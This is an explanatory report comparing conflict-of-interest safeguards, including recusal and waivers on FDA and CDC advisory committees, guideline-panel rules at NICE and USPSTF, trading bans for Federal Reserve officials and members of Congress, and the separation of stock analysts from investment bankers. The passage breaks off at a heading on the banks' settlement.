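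Recusal doesn't cover members of the public, any of whom may speak in the open part of a meeting. The FDA encourages these speakers to declare their interests but doesn't require it. PharmaVoice reports that speakers with a declared conflict gave 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for those without. The pattern was much weaker and less consistent for members' votes. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to links between the representatives who sit on its committees and groups that drug companies fund.

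### The cost in expertise

In 2005 an advisory committee considered the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist present, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Strict conflict rules make such gaps in expertise more likely, at least in fields where most leading researchers work with industry.

The 2007 law is the closest thing to a test of a stricter rule. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the law took effect and that votes for approval became more common, the opposite of what we'd expect if conflicted members had been pushing weak drugs through. It also found that expertise influenced votes more than financial ties did, so the less expert replacements may have been less critical. However, the law applied to every committee at once, so the rise in yes votes could also reflect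 a change in the drugs under review, and some of the extra yes votes may have been correct.

Whether the FDA can find equally skilled experts without conflicts probably depends on the field. In Lurie's study, conflict rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. Seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20% or less, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that the FDA could assemble largely unconflicted committees if it tried. But they didn't measure whether those committees were as skilled as the others. The cancer committee's 24 waivers suggest that the FDA still has trouble replacing some specialists.

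### The FDA's industry representatives

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. He cited low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. The law still requires some committees, including those on new drugs, to have an industry representative. On the opioid committees that GAO examined, the industry representative can't vote, so removing such members could change the discussion but not the number of votes cast.

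Rules about who sits on a committee also matter less if the agency rarely convenes one. A researcher told the Harvard Gazette, in *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), that committee meetings had been declining for a decade, and that under the current administration the FDA had cancelled nearly all of them and instead convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts on the administration's favourite topics. The FDA held five such "expert panels" in 2025, and its officials told GAO that the federal law on advisory committees doesn't cover them.

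### The dismissal of the vaccine panel

At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. Members had to stay out of discussions and votes on any product in which they had a current conflict, but could take part in the rest.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and appointed replacements. He had called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He had also claimed that 97% of its members had conflicts, citing a congressional report from 2000. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025) traces that figure to a 2009 audit of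 disclosure forms from all of the CDC's advisory bodies. The audit counted forms with omissions, a much broader category than conflicts.

That August, *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reported how common conflicts had been. Kanter also wrote the 2014 voting study, and Lurie led the 2006 one. Across 99 meetings of the CDC panel, the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. It averaged 6.2% from 2016 onwards, or less than one member per meeting. Most of these conflicts were research funding, and less than 1% of members had consulting income, shares or royalties.

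The figures rely on what members disclosed, and a low rate of conflicts doesn't prove that the advice was good. The figures also don't show that a rule caused the decline. Kanter and colleagues suggest that the 2007 cap may have helped, but it applied to the FDA, not the CDC, and the CDC panel's rate had already fallen a long way by then. Still, a general claim that the panel was full of conflicted members was about 20 years out of date.

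Some supporters of the dismissals object to the old members' opinions. Aaron Siri, a lawyer, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members cared almost only about promoting vaccines and that Kennedy's appointees brought some balance. If he's right, recusal for financial conflicts couldn't have solved the problem. The new panel did vote differently, for example by weakening the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B, but we can't attribute that change to the removal of industry money because Kennedy's appointees also held different views.

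The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had probably broken the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. He found that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and that Kennedy had skipped the usual screening, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy's Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* (2026). Murphy blocked 13 appointees, suspended the new panel's votes and halted the CDC's cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. One appointee, Retsef Levi, said that the judge wasn't qualified to assess the members' expertise and that they had tried to "follow the science", according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026). The Defender is published by Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that opposes the ruling.

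The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the panel couldn't meet because the court might block any new members too. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the chief appeals judge criticised the order for not explaining why blocking the appointees was justified. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health. Siri supports the removals but thinks the government could have appointed a new panel at any time.

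*Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026), from the newsletter thevaccinecourt, reports that the court's docket showed no decision as of 10 November. The CDC had cancelled the panel's March, June and October meetings, and the next was due in February 2027. The CDC had asked for nominations, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) reports that Kennedy had not seated any replacements.

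Older recommendations still stand, but most private insurers don't have to cover a new vaccine until the panel recommends it. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, and one 63-year-old with asthma paid $40 for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026). If the panel doesn't recommend the vaccine until January 2027, many private plans may not have to cover it until January 2029.

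## Conflict-of-interest limits on clinical guideline panels

An FDA committee usually judges one product at a time, while a clinical guideline panel advises doctors on how to treat or prevent a whole condition. The panel's advice can stay in force for years and can also determine who pays. American insurers must cover in full any preventive service graded A or B by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 outside experts.

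A panel first chooses its questions, including which treatments to compare and which outcomes to count. It then grades the evidence and decides what to recommend and how strongly. A strong recommendation is meant for nearly every eligible patient, while a weak one leaves more of the decision to the doctor and patient.

A conflict can affect each step. Suppose the cardiologist with shares in a drug company joins a panel on preventing blood clots in hospital patients. In an invented trial, scans find leg clots in 10 of every 100 untreated patients and 5 of every 100 who take her company's drug. Most of these clots cause no symptoms, and only 1 in 100 untreated patients falls ill from one, compared with 0.5 in 100 on the drug. The drug also causes one serious bleed per 100 patients. If the panel counts every clot, the drug prevents five clots for each serious bleed it causes. If the panel counts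 only the clots that make people ill, the drug causes two serious bleeds for each illness it prevents. The cardiologist could change the recommendation by persuading the panel to count every clot, without misreading any data. She could also argue that the evidence deserves a higher grade, or that a weak recommendation should be strong.

### The main standards

The US Institute of Medicine published standards for trustworthy guidelines in 2011. They require candidates for a panel to disclose their interests in writing before selection, according to *Standards for Guideline Development*, in which the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) compares the standards with its own practice. The Institute also wanted panels without conflicts wherever possible. If a panel couldn't do its work without conflicted specialists, they should be a minority and should not chair it.

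A cap on the share of conflicted members still leaves those members with a lot of influence. On a 12-member panel that decides by simple majority, five conflicted members who vote together need only two of the other seven votes to win.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, went further in 2015. Under its principles, experts with conflicts may contribute to the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. The principles are voluntary. In *The ARIA® guidelines and the EUFOREA non-evidence-based algorithm cannot be compared* (2025), supporters of one set of allergy guidelines complain that a rival group's paper listed no conflicts, although the network's fourth principle calls for public disclosure.

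The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, doesn't let anyone chair a single-topic panel if they have a direct financial or professional interest in the topic (NICE, 2025). For example, a cardiologist known for research on heart failure can't chair the panel on acute heart failure. NICE also refuses to appoint anyone who would probably have to miss more than half of the discussions.

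Ordinary members with a direct financial interest in an item normally leave the room. NICE also uses "partial exclusion", in which a member can discuss a topic, or only answer questions about it, but cannot take part in the decision.

These rules have some gaps. A member who consults for the maker of the drug under review can stay and vote if her work is for a different product, unless that work provides most of her income. She can usually also take part if she sold her shares before the meeting. Members declare interests from the 12 months before they join, although NICE may ask about older ones.

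The Task Force's rules were stricter in some respects. As of December 2025, USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 1* required members to disclose interests of any amount from the previous 36 months, including those of their parents and other close relatives. The chair and two vice-chairs reviewed the forms. A relevant tie worth more than $1,000 could bar a member from leading a topic or, in the strictest case, from discussing it and voting on it.

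| Standard | Conflicted members | Chair | Discussion and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 2011 | A minority at most | No conflicts | No general ban on voting |
| Guidelines International Network, 2015 | Avoid where possible | No direct financial conflict, or an unconflicted co-chair leads | May discuss, but nobody with a direct financial conflict decides |
| NICE, 2025 | None likely to miss over half the discussions | No direct interest in the topic (single-topic panels) | Leave the room, or discuss without deciding |
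| USPSTF, end of 2025 | No "substantial" conflicts on appointment | Vice-chairs review the chair's conflicts | Restrictions up to leaving the room |

As an added check, the World Health Organization publishes the names and short biographies of proposed panel members before they meet, so that anyone can object.

The Task Force's voting rule also complicates recusal. A recommendation passes only if two-thirds of the current members vote yes, which is 11 of 16. If three members are recused, 11 of the remaining 13, or 85%, must vote yes. Recusal removes the influence of a member who would gain from the recommendation. But recusing a member who would lose from it, perhaps because she owns shares in a rival product, has the same effect as her voting no.

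### The chest physicians' ninth edition

The American College of Chest Physicians, a medical society, publishes influential guidelines on drugs that prevent blood clots. Under the eighth edition, most hospital patients qualified for injections of low-molecular-weight heparin, according to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*. The first author of that advice had disclosed research grants from two drug companies, consulting fees from eight and speaking fees from five. Six of those companies made clot-preventing drugs.

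For the ninth edition, published in 2012, the college put a methodologist without important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Methodologists specialize in judging research rather than treating the disease. Clinical experts still contributed their knowledge, but the college intended to exclude those with serious conflicts from final decisions on the affected recommendations. It treated intellectual conflicts, such as having built a career on one side of a question, as seriously as financial ones.

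An unconflicted chapter leader influences which outcomes the panel counts, how it grades the trials, and how it votes, whereas a cap on conflicted members affects mainly the final vote. The ninth edition gave much less weight to clots that only a scan would find, and it advised against preventive drugs for medical patients at low risk.

We can't tell how much of this change came from the conflict policy, because the college revised its methods for weighing evidence at the same time and newer trials had appeared. But a panel of heavily conflicted specialists might never have adopted the new methods, so some of their effect may be due to the policy.

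The college also restricted the role of the eighth edition's first author because of his financial and intellectual conflicts. Three months after the ninth edition came out, he was first author of a new Canadian hospital guide on preventing clots, partly funded by Pfizer, which sold one of the drugs. The way the guide used scan-detected clots exaggerated the benefit of heparin, according to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis*, which argues against routine use of the drugs and so isn't neutral. He was also the main consultant on clots to the body that accredits Canadian hospitals. The college's rule couldn't apply to either role, and Canadian hospitals may have paid more attention to their accreditor than to an American medical society.

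### Whether conflicted panels recommend more

Researchers can seldom apply the vote-removal test from the FDA studies to guidelines, because panels tend to work by consensus and rarely publish individual votes. They usually compare whole guidelines instead. Nejstgaard and colleagues combined such studies in a 2020 systematic review. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports their result for guidelines, a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). If half of the guidelines by authors without conflicts favoured a drug, we would expect about 63% of those by conflicted authors to favour it, with a confidence interval of about 47% to 85%.

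The estimate for guidelines alone is therefore compatible with no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues also studied advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. The combined estimate for all four kinds of document was also 1.26, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44. This makes some association likely, but it assumes that conflicts work similarly in guidelines and in opinion pieces, even though no panel debates an opinion piece. Companies may also hire experts who already like their drugs, as they may with the FDA's advisers, so the association doesn't show how much a stricter rule would change.

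To learn whether a conflict-of-interest rule changes recommendations, researchers would have to compare a panel's recommendations before and after it adopted the rule, ideally alongside panels that did not. The studies behind the 1.26 estimate compare guidelines whose authors did and didn't have conflicts, so they don't measure the effect of a rule. *The Elephant in the Operating Room* (2026), an article on payments to surgeons, says that the effect of measures such as Australia's national guidance on conflicts in guideline panels is unknown. The chest physicians' change of policy is the natural case to study, but it involved one society and several simultaneous changes, so it could give only a rough answer.

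### Whether panels follow their own rules

There is much more evidence on compliance, and most of it is discouraging. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review that found reported financial conflicts in 45% of guidelines and undisclosed ones among 32% of authors. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology*, also from 2019, examined 12 years of guidelines from leading anaesthesia journals. Disclosure became more common over that period, and half of the guidelines reported members' conflicts or a sponsor, but only seven explained how the panel had handled the conflicts.

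*Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) compared organisations' stated policies with the guidelines they produced.

| Organisations' stated rule | Organisations that broke it in at least one guideline |
|---|---|
| Most panel members must have no conflicts | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Guidelines must publish members' conflicts | 9 of 55 (16%) |
| Companies may not directly fund guidelines | 3 of 47 (6%) |

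The 61% is a share of organisations, not guidelines, so an organisation was included if even one of its panels had a majority of members with conflicts. The researchers could identify these majorities only from disclosed ties, so they would have missed panels whose members hid theirs. Some organisations report that they met the rule. *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer*, a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, states that most panel members disclosed nothing that counted as a conflict under the society's policy, but readers have to look up how the policy defines one.

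Self-reporting can fail almost completely. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013), a Danish study, examined 45 guidelines with 254 authors and found a conflict-of-interest statement in only one. The researchers searched for ties themselves and found them for 135 authors (53%), most often consulting, advisory board work or employment. Conflicted authors were a majority in 24 guidelines, and in eight of those every author had a conflict. Under a rule that conflicted members must be a minority, more than half of these panels would have needed new members, but readers could not have known this from the guidelines.

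Older reviews found much the same. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies and reported that most guidelines had authors with ties to industry. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (2012) cites a check of more than 200 American guidelines, half of which gave no information about funding or authors' financial conflicts.

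All of these audits are at least seven years old, and disclosure has probably improved since. Public payment records now make it easier to check authors' statements, and NICE tells its staff to consult the British register before appointing anyone. But if many authors in the "no conflict" group of a study on outcomes had undeclared ties, the two groups were more alike than they looked, and the study probably underestimated any real difference between them.

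### Lost expertise, and a way to keep it

Strict limits can leave a guideline panel, like an FDA committee, with too few specialists, and such a panel may misread a trial or give advice that doctors can't follow. NICE partly accepts this argument. It may let a member who earns money from private practice take part if excluding her would leave the panel short of clinical knowledge and she has little to gain from the recommendation.

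The usual reply is that a panel needs to hear from experts but needn't give them a vote. USPSTF told a House committee that it consulted specialists on each topic but did not seat them as voting members, because its advice is for primary care doctors, it covers more than 100 topics, and its recommendations often affect specialists' livelihoods. Radiologists, for example, earn money from the mammograms that a breast cancer screening panel might recommend, whether or not any company pays them. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of this kind of interest, covering 12 guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast screening, but the confidence interval of 0.92 to 4.77 is too wide to establish a difference.

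Restricting a specialist to answering questions makes it harder for her to sway the voting members, but she may have no chance to correct a mistake nobody asks about. The chest physicians' approach seems the better compromise because specialists can speak freely while someone without a stake runs the discussion and drafts the advice.

The Task Force has recently moved in the other direction. In September 2026 Kennedy, the health secretary, appointed new members, including radiologists, gastroenterologists and cardiologists. Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*, reported fears that specialists would recommend too much screening, leading to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. Aaron Carroll, who heads the research group AcademyHealth, argued that primary care doctors see both the harms and the benefits of screening.

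Two months later, The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts of interest* (2026) described waivers that The New York Times had obtained. Cronin's *Half of Kennedy's Appointees to Panel Can Keep Drug Stocks* reported that the four members' holdings included shares in Eli Lilly, Merck, Pfizer and the insurer Cigna. Previously, the government expected candidates to sell such shares or decline the post. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that every member had received a waiver, including two who own private practices that could benefit from the panel's advice (UA.News' *All USPSTF members in the US granted conflict-of-interest waivers*). The two counts may differ because STAT included waivers for less troubling interests, such as a job at a public university that treats patients.

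The waivers let members join the panel but don't necessarily let them vote on everything. USPSTF's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures* records that at the November 2026 meeting, three members were recused from cervical cancer screening and a fourth from unhealthy alcohol use. It lists other members' published articles and research grants but gives no reasons for these recusals, because federal ethics law keeps the financial details confidential. Under the earlier manual, the Task Force posted summaries of its members' most serious conflicts, including financial ones. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether a colleague with holdings similar to a recused member's should also have withdrawn.

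Senators Angus King and Elizabeth Warren have since introduced a bill to write the Task Force's membership standards and conflict rules into law, according to UA.News' *US senators introduce bill on conflicts of interest in medical panel*.

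## Divestment and trading bans for public officials

Most rules on public officials' investments do not require officials to sell them. The Task Force's new members, by contrast, would have had to sell theirs if they had not received waivers.

Share ownership by public officials can cause two problems. An official may use what she learns at work to trade at a profit, which cheats other investors but doesn't necessarily affect her official decisions. She may also make different decisions because of what she owns, which can harm the public even if she never trades. Many rules address only one of these problems.

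| Tool, from weakest to strongest | Trading on inside knowledge | Decisions bent by a holding |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting trades | Others can spot suspicious trades afterwards | Others can see the stake |
| Advance clearance and holding periods | Makes quick, well-timed trades hard | No effect, since she keeps the stake |
| Blind trust | She no longer chooses the trades | Weakens the stake as the trustee replaces her assets |
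| Recusal | No effect on her trades | Keeps her out of the decisions it covers |
| Forced sale | Ends it only if she can't buy new shares | Removes the stake |

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's investments without telling her what he buys and sells. The official still knows what she put in, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee sells those assets. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute that covers FDA advisers also requires most executive branch employees to recuse themselves when they have a financial conflict. It doesn't apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

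### A sale under a tax certificate

An official who has to sell shares may face a large tax bill in a year she didn't choose. Since 1989, US law has let her postpone it. She must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before she sells, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 2634.1001*, a copy of the regulation. She then has 60 days to put the proceeds into permitted investments, such as a diversified fund. PolicyRisk's *§1043 Sale of Property to Comply with Conflict-of-interest Requirements* explains that the untaxed gain reduces the new investment's tax basis, the purchase price assumed for tax purposes when she sells it.

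Suppose the cardiologist takes a full-time job at the FDA. She bought her drug company shares for $40,000 and they are now worth $200,000. The table assumes a 20% tax on gains and a fund that doubles in value before she sells it.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax when she sells the shares | $32,000 | $0 |
| Amount she puts in the fund | $168,000 | $200,000 |
| Tax basis of the fund | $168,000 | $40,000 |
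| Value of the fund after it doubles | $336,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax when she sells the fund | $33,600 | $72,000 |
| What she has left | $302,400 | $328,000 |

She pays more tax in the end but is $25,600 better off, because the $32,000 stayed invested in the meantime. If she had put only $180,000 into the fund, she would have owed tax immediately on the other $20,000.

The statute, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, limits the relief to executive branch staff, judicial officers, and their spouses and dependent children. It excludes special government employees, so the cardiologist couldn't have used it as a member of an FDA advisory committee. Members of Congress don't qualify either.

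### The Federal Reserve's rules

In 2020 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, intervened heavily in financial markets to protect the economy from Covid-19. Its ethics staff emailed the members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, and asked them to consider avoiding unnecessary trades for several months, but did not require it (Central Banking's *Fed ethics officials warned against trades*). In 2021 it emerged that three top officials, two of whom ran regional Reserve Banks, had made unusual trades during 2020, and all three resigned, according to Fortune (2022).

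The Federal Reserve announced new rules in October 2021 and adopted them in February 2022. The current version, *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading* (2022), covers governors, Reserve Bank presidents and senior staff, along with their spouses and minor children. They may not buy individual stocks, or funds that concentrate in one industry. They may not own individual bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies as investments, and newcomers have six months to sell them.

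An official who wants to trade a permitted security must give 45 days' notice, naming the security, the amount and a trading window of at most seven days. She can't withdraw the notice, and an ethics official must clear the trade. She must normally hold what she buys for a year. The FOMC meets eight times a year, or about every 46 days, so she will usually trade after a meeting whose outcome she didn't know when she gave notice. This resembles preregistration, since she commits to the trade before she has the information she could exploit.

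The rules limit conflicts of interest in officials' trades more than in their decisions. They ban buying individual stocks but generally don't require officials to sell those they already own, except for shares in the large dealers that trade government bonds with the Fed. Even an official who holds only diversified funds gains when a rate cut lifts the whole market.

In 2024 the Fed extended its strictest limits to more staff and announced a new system for checking compliance. Under the policy, the FOMC's general counsel must now collect brokerage statements from every covered official and from a sample of other staff, whereas the FDA relies on what its advisers report.

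Officials have still broken the rules. In 2024 the Fed's inspector general criticised trades that outside managers had made for Raphael Bostic, the president of the Atlanta Fed, during blackout periods, most of them before the new rules. The inspector general found no evidence that Bostic had used confidential information. Adriana Kugler, a governor, resigned in August 2025, and filings released that November showed purchases of individual stocks that the 2022 rules prohibit. In both cases the ban depended on the officials' own disclosures, the weakest tool in the table, to reveal the breaches.

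The Reserve Banks' outside directors are not on the policy's list of covered people. *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials* (Campbell, September 2026) reported that the inspector general had found inconsistencies in how the banks check prospective directors' shareholdings. A trading ban also doesn't stop an official from talking to people who trade. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, attended a private dinner with bankers and hedge fund executives the day after the Fed's June 2026 rate vote, and the inspector general is reviewing whether she broke the limits on officials' speech around meetings (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Banking dinner puts Fed vice chair under investigation*, 2026). She says she disclosed nothing that wasn't already public.

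No study seems to have tested whether the 2022 rules changed officials' returns or their votes on interest rates. Such a study would be hard to do because the FOMC has only 19 participants. The Fed's stated aim was public confidence, which a rule can improve without changing officials' decisions.

### Lawmakers' returns before and after the STOCK Act

Members of Congress used to report their trades on paper once a year, so up to 17 months could pass before anyone saw them. The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 stated explicitly that insider trading law applies to them and required them to report trades above $1,000 online within 45 days. Congress removed the Act's requirement for a searchable database in 2013, according to *Did Politicians Use Non-Public Macroeconomic Information in Their Stock Trades?* (Karadas, Schlosky and Hall, 2021), which adds that no politician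 had been found guilty under the Act. The fine for failing to report a trade is $200 (American Council on Science and Health, *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*).

Researchers disagree about whether members of Congress had much of a trading advantage for restrictions to remove. Ziobrowski and colleagues found that portfolios copying senators' trades in the 1990s beat the market by about 12% a year, and those copying House members' trades beat it by about 6%. Eggers and Hainmueller replied in *Capitol Losses* that the 12% depended on one way of weighting the trades. They reconstructed members' actual portfolios for 2004–2008 and found that the average one trailed an index fund by 2–3% a year.

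Others think a few members did have an advantage and lost it in 2012. Karadas (2019), in *Trading on Private Information*, found that buying what powerful Republicans bought and betting against what they sold, with each stock held for a week, earned more than 35% a year in 2004–2010, or about 0.6% per trade. The profit disappeared after the Act. But powerful Republicans were the best-performing of several groups, and a group picked for its high returns will often do worse later even if the law doesn't change.

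In the 2021 study, Karadas and colleagues tested whether members' trades as a whole predicted the market. For each company, they subtracted the number of sellers from the number of buyers over three months and divided by the total. Six buyers and two sellers would give (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. They then averaged this over all companies and checked whether a high average preceded a rise in the market. It did before the Act, but the relationship weakened when they added the trades from 2012 to 2014. They conclude that politicians had used confidential economic information and that the Act deterred them. But they had under three years of data after the Act and no control group, so the weaker relationship could also reflect different market conditions.

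Trades through politically connected brokers offer a better clue to the Act's effect. *Profiting from connections* reports that politicians made extra profits on these trades before the Act, and that the profits disappeared around the time it passed but later returned. The profits should have stayed low if the legal change had been responsible, so temporary public scrutiny fits the pattern better.

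Senators made 2,475 transactions in 2015, down 67% from 7,582 in 2010, according to a 2017 count by Holman, though 2010 was the peak year. *Relief Rally* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,378 purchases and 3,881 sales by senators from 2012 to March 2020, and found that after six months the purchases had trailed similar stocks by 0.17 percentage points. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) extended the analysis to all members of Congress and their families up to 2023, and found that their portfolios at best matched the market.

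However, an average can hide a few well-informed trades. Stocks that senators sold after a 24 January 2020 committee briefing on Covid-19 later underperformed the market by 9%.

### Congressional leaders

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, studied 20 lawmakers who traded both before and after becoming a party leader, such as Speaker or whip, between 1995 and 2021. They compared each leader with an ordinary member of similar age, tenure, party, chamber and gender. Before the promotion, the two groups had similar and rather poor returns. Afterwards, the leaders beat their peers by 47 percentage points a year.

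This study uses a difference-in-differences design with a plausible control group. It doesn't contradict Chen and Sacerdote, since 20 leaders barely affect the average for more than 500 members of Congress. The pattern of trades also suggests inside knowledge. Leaders' trades did better when their party controlled the chamber, and the companies whose shares they sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings soon afterwards. Their trades also predicted news that company executives would have known about, such as dividend increases, but didn't predict lawsuits.

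Still, 47 points a year is nearly four times the contested 12% for senators, and with only 20 leaders, a few very profitable trades could account for much of it. The study covers years both before and after 2012, so the 47-point figure doesn't measure the Act's effect, although Wei and Zhou conclude that disclosure has not eliminated the leaders' advantage.

### Trading by regulators' staff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices insider trading but allows its own staff to own some shares. Using records from a freedom of information request, Rajgopal and White (2014) found that buying the US stocks SEC employees bought and betting against those they sold earned about 8.5% a year. The profit came from betting against the stocks they sold. Employees made some of these sales shortly before the SEC took action against the company.

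The SEC replied that its ethics office had approved the trades and that its rules had forced many of the sales. Staff have to sell a company's shares before working on a case against it. If that explains the pattern, employees avoided losses because of inside information even if none of them behaved badly. An agency could avoid this by barring staff from owning individual stocks, so that no sale depended on a particular case.

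### Whether holdings change policy

There is less evidence on the second problem, that officials' investments influence their decisions. Tahoun (2014) found that companies whose shares members of Congress owned were more likely to receive government grants and contracts. Wei and Zhou report in *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* that companies won more federal contracts in the one to two years after leaders bought their shares, including more contracts awarded without competition. The leaders' parties also became more likely to vote for bills that would help those companies.

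Inside knowledge could produce the same pattern. A majority leader who knows that a shipbuilding bill will pass next month can buy shares in a shipyard without changing any votes. Or she may already own the shares and then push for the bill. Leaders' purchases predicted favourable votes better than their sales predicted hostile ones, which favours the second explanation, because someone who merely foresaw the votes should profit from both kinds. But people also sell shares for ordinary reasons, such as paying for a house, which would make sales a weaker predictor of votes.

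Shared interests are another possible cause. *Unreadable Political Trades*, a 2026 working paper, found that pairs of legislators who had disclosed trades in the same stocks in filings that computers couldn't read were more than six percentage points more likely to co-sponsor bills in the six months after a major fiscal act. Legislators who are friends might well exchange stock tips and co-sponsor each other's bills without either causing the other. Members also tend to own shares in companies from their home states, which they'd have reason to help anyway.

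Nobody seems to have compared officials' decisions before and after a forced sale, so the case for forced sales rests on the reasoning that officials should be less biased without a financial stake.

### Bills to ban trading, and the cost to recruits

In July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act by 232 votes to 198 (Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026)). It would bar members, their spouses and dependent children from buying publicly traded stocks, and require them to announce sales at least a week ahead. On 30 September the Senate voted 53 to 47 to advance the bill, but it needed 60 votes. Democrats objected to an unrelated photo identification requirement for voters and said the bill was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*.

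The bill would have let members keep all the shares they already owned, so it would have done little to stop those holdings from biasing their decisions. It also exempted the president. *"Put a Real Ban on the Floor If You're Serious"*, in the left-leaning outlet Common Dreams, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Donald Trump made more than 21,000 trades in 2025. A bipartisan bill that would force members to sell their shares has stalled in the House.

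The usual objection to forced sales is that they discourage good candidates. The government recognizes this concern, and the official purpose of the tax relief includes attracting and keeping staff. But there appears to be no reliable count of people who turned down a post because they would have had to sell. The number of certificates issued doesn't measure this, because certificates go only to people who accepted.

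The returns studies suggest that selling would cost most members of Congress little. If a member's $500,000 of shares trails an index fund by 2–3% a year, as Eggers and Hainmueller found for the average portfolio, switching to the fund would earn her $10,000–15,000 more a year. The tax due on the sale is a more serious cost, but Congress could postpone it by extending the certificates to its own members. The objection is strongest for someone who owns a large part of a private company, because even with tax relief she may be unable to find a buyer at a fair price within a few months.

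## Separating stock analysts from investment bankers

A stock analyst who owns no shares can still have a conflict of interest because of her employer's other business. A large Wall Street firm employs investment bankers, who help companies sell shares and bonds and advise them on mergers, and analysts, who tell investors whether to buy those companies' shares. The companies pay the bankers' fees and would presumably rather hire a bank whose analyst likes their stock. The analyst can't remove this conflict by selling shares, but a regulator can stop her pay from depending on the bankers' fees. US regulators tried this in 2003.

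### How research served the bankers

In the late 1990s many banks treated research as part of the sales effort. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), state and federal investigators alleged that analysts helped to pitch for banking business and promoted new share issues to big investors. Firms allegedly set analysts' pay partly by how much they had helped the bankers. The investigators also alleged that bankers evaluated the analysts' work, influenced which companies the analysts covered, and implied to prospective clients that favourable research would come with the deal.

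Suppose a bank hopes to earn a $20 million fee for selling a software company's new shares, and 1% of the fee would go into the bonus of the bank's analyst who covers the company. The shares trade at $50, and she thinks they are worth $30. If she publishes that opinion, the company may hire another bank, and she would lose $200,000. If she rates the shares a buy, investors who follow her advice will lose money when the price falls.

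Between 1996 and 2000, analysts' buy recommendations outnumbered their sell recommendations by as much as 35 to 1, according to a 2006 study by Barber and colleagues cited by GAO. Some of this optimism was probably sincere, since share prices were booming.

The favourable ratings may not have won much business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003) studied 16,625 US share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations made a bank more likely to win the work. The bank's reputation and its past dealings with the company mattered more. But bankers could still have pressed analysts for good ratings in the mistaken belief that they would help, and research was more biased around larger deals.

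Researchers also disagree about whether the bias hurt investors. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the bias was especially strong during the late-1990s bubble, but that share prices and trading volumes moved as though investors discounted conflicted opinions. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), whose study GAO cites, found that misleading recommendations shifted wealth from individual investors to institutions. Both findings could be right if professionals discounted the ratings and small investors did not.

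### What the banks agreed to

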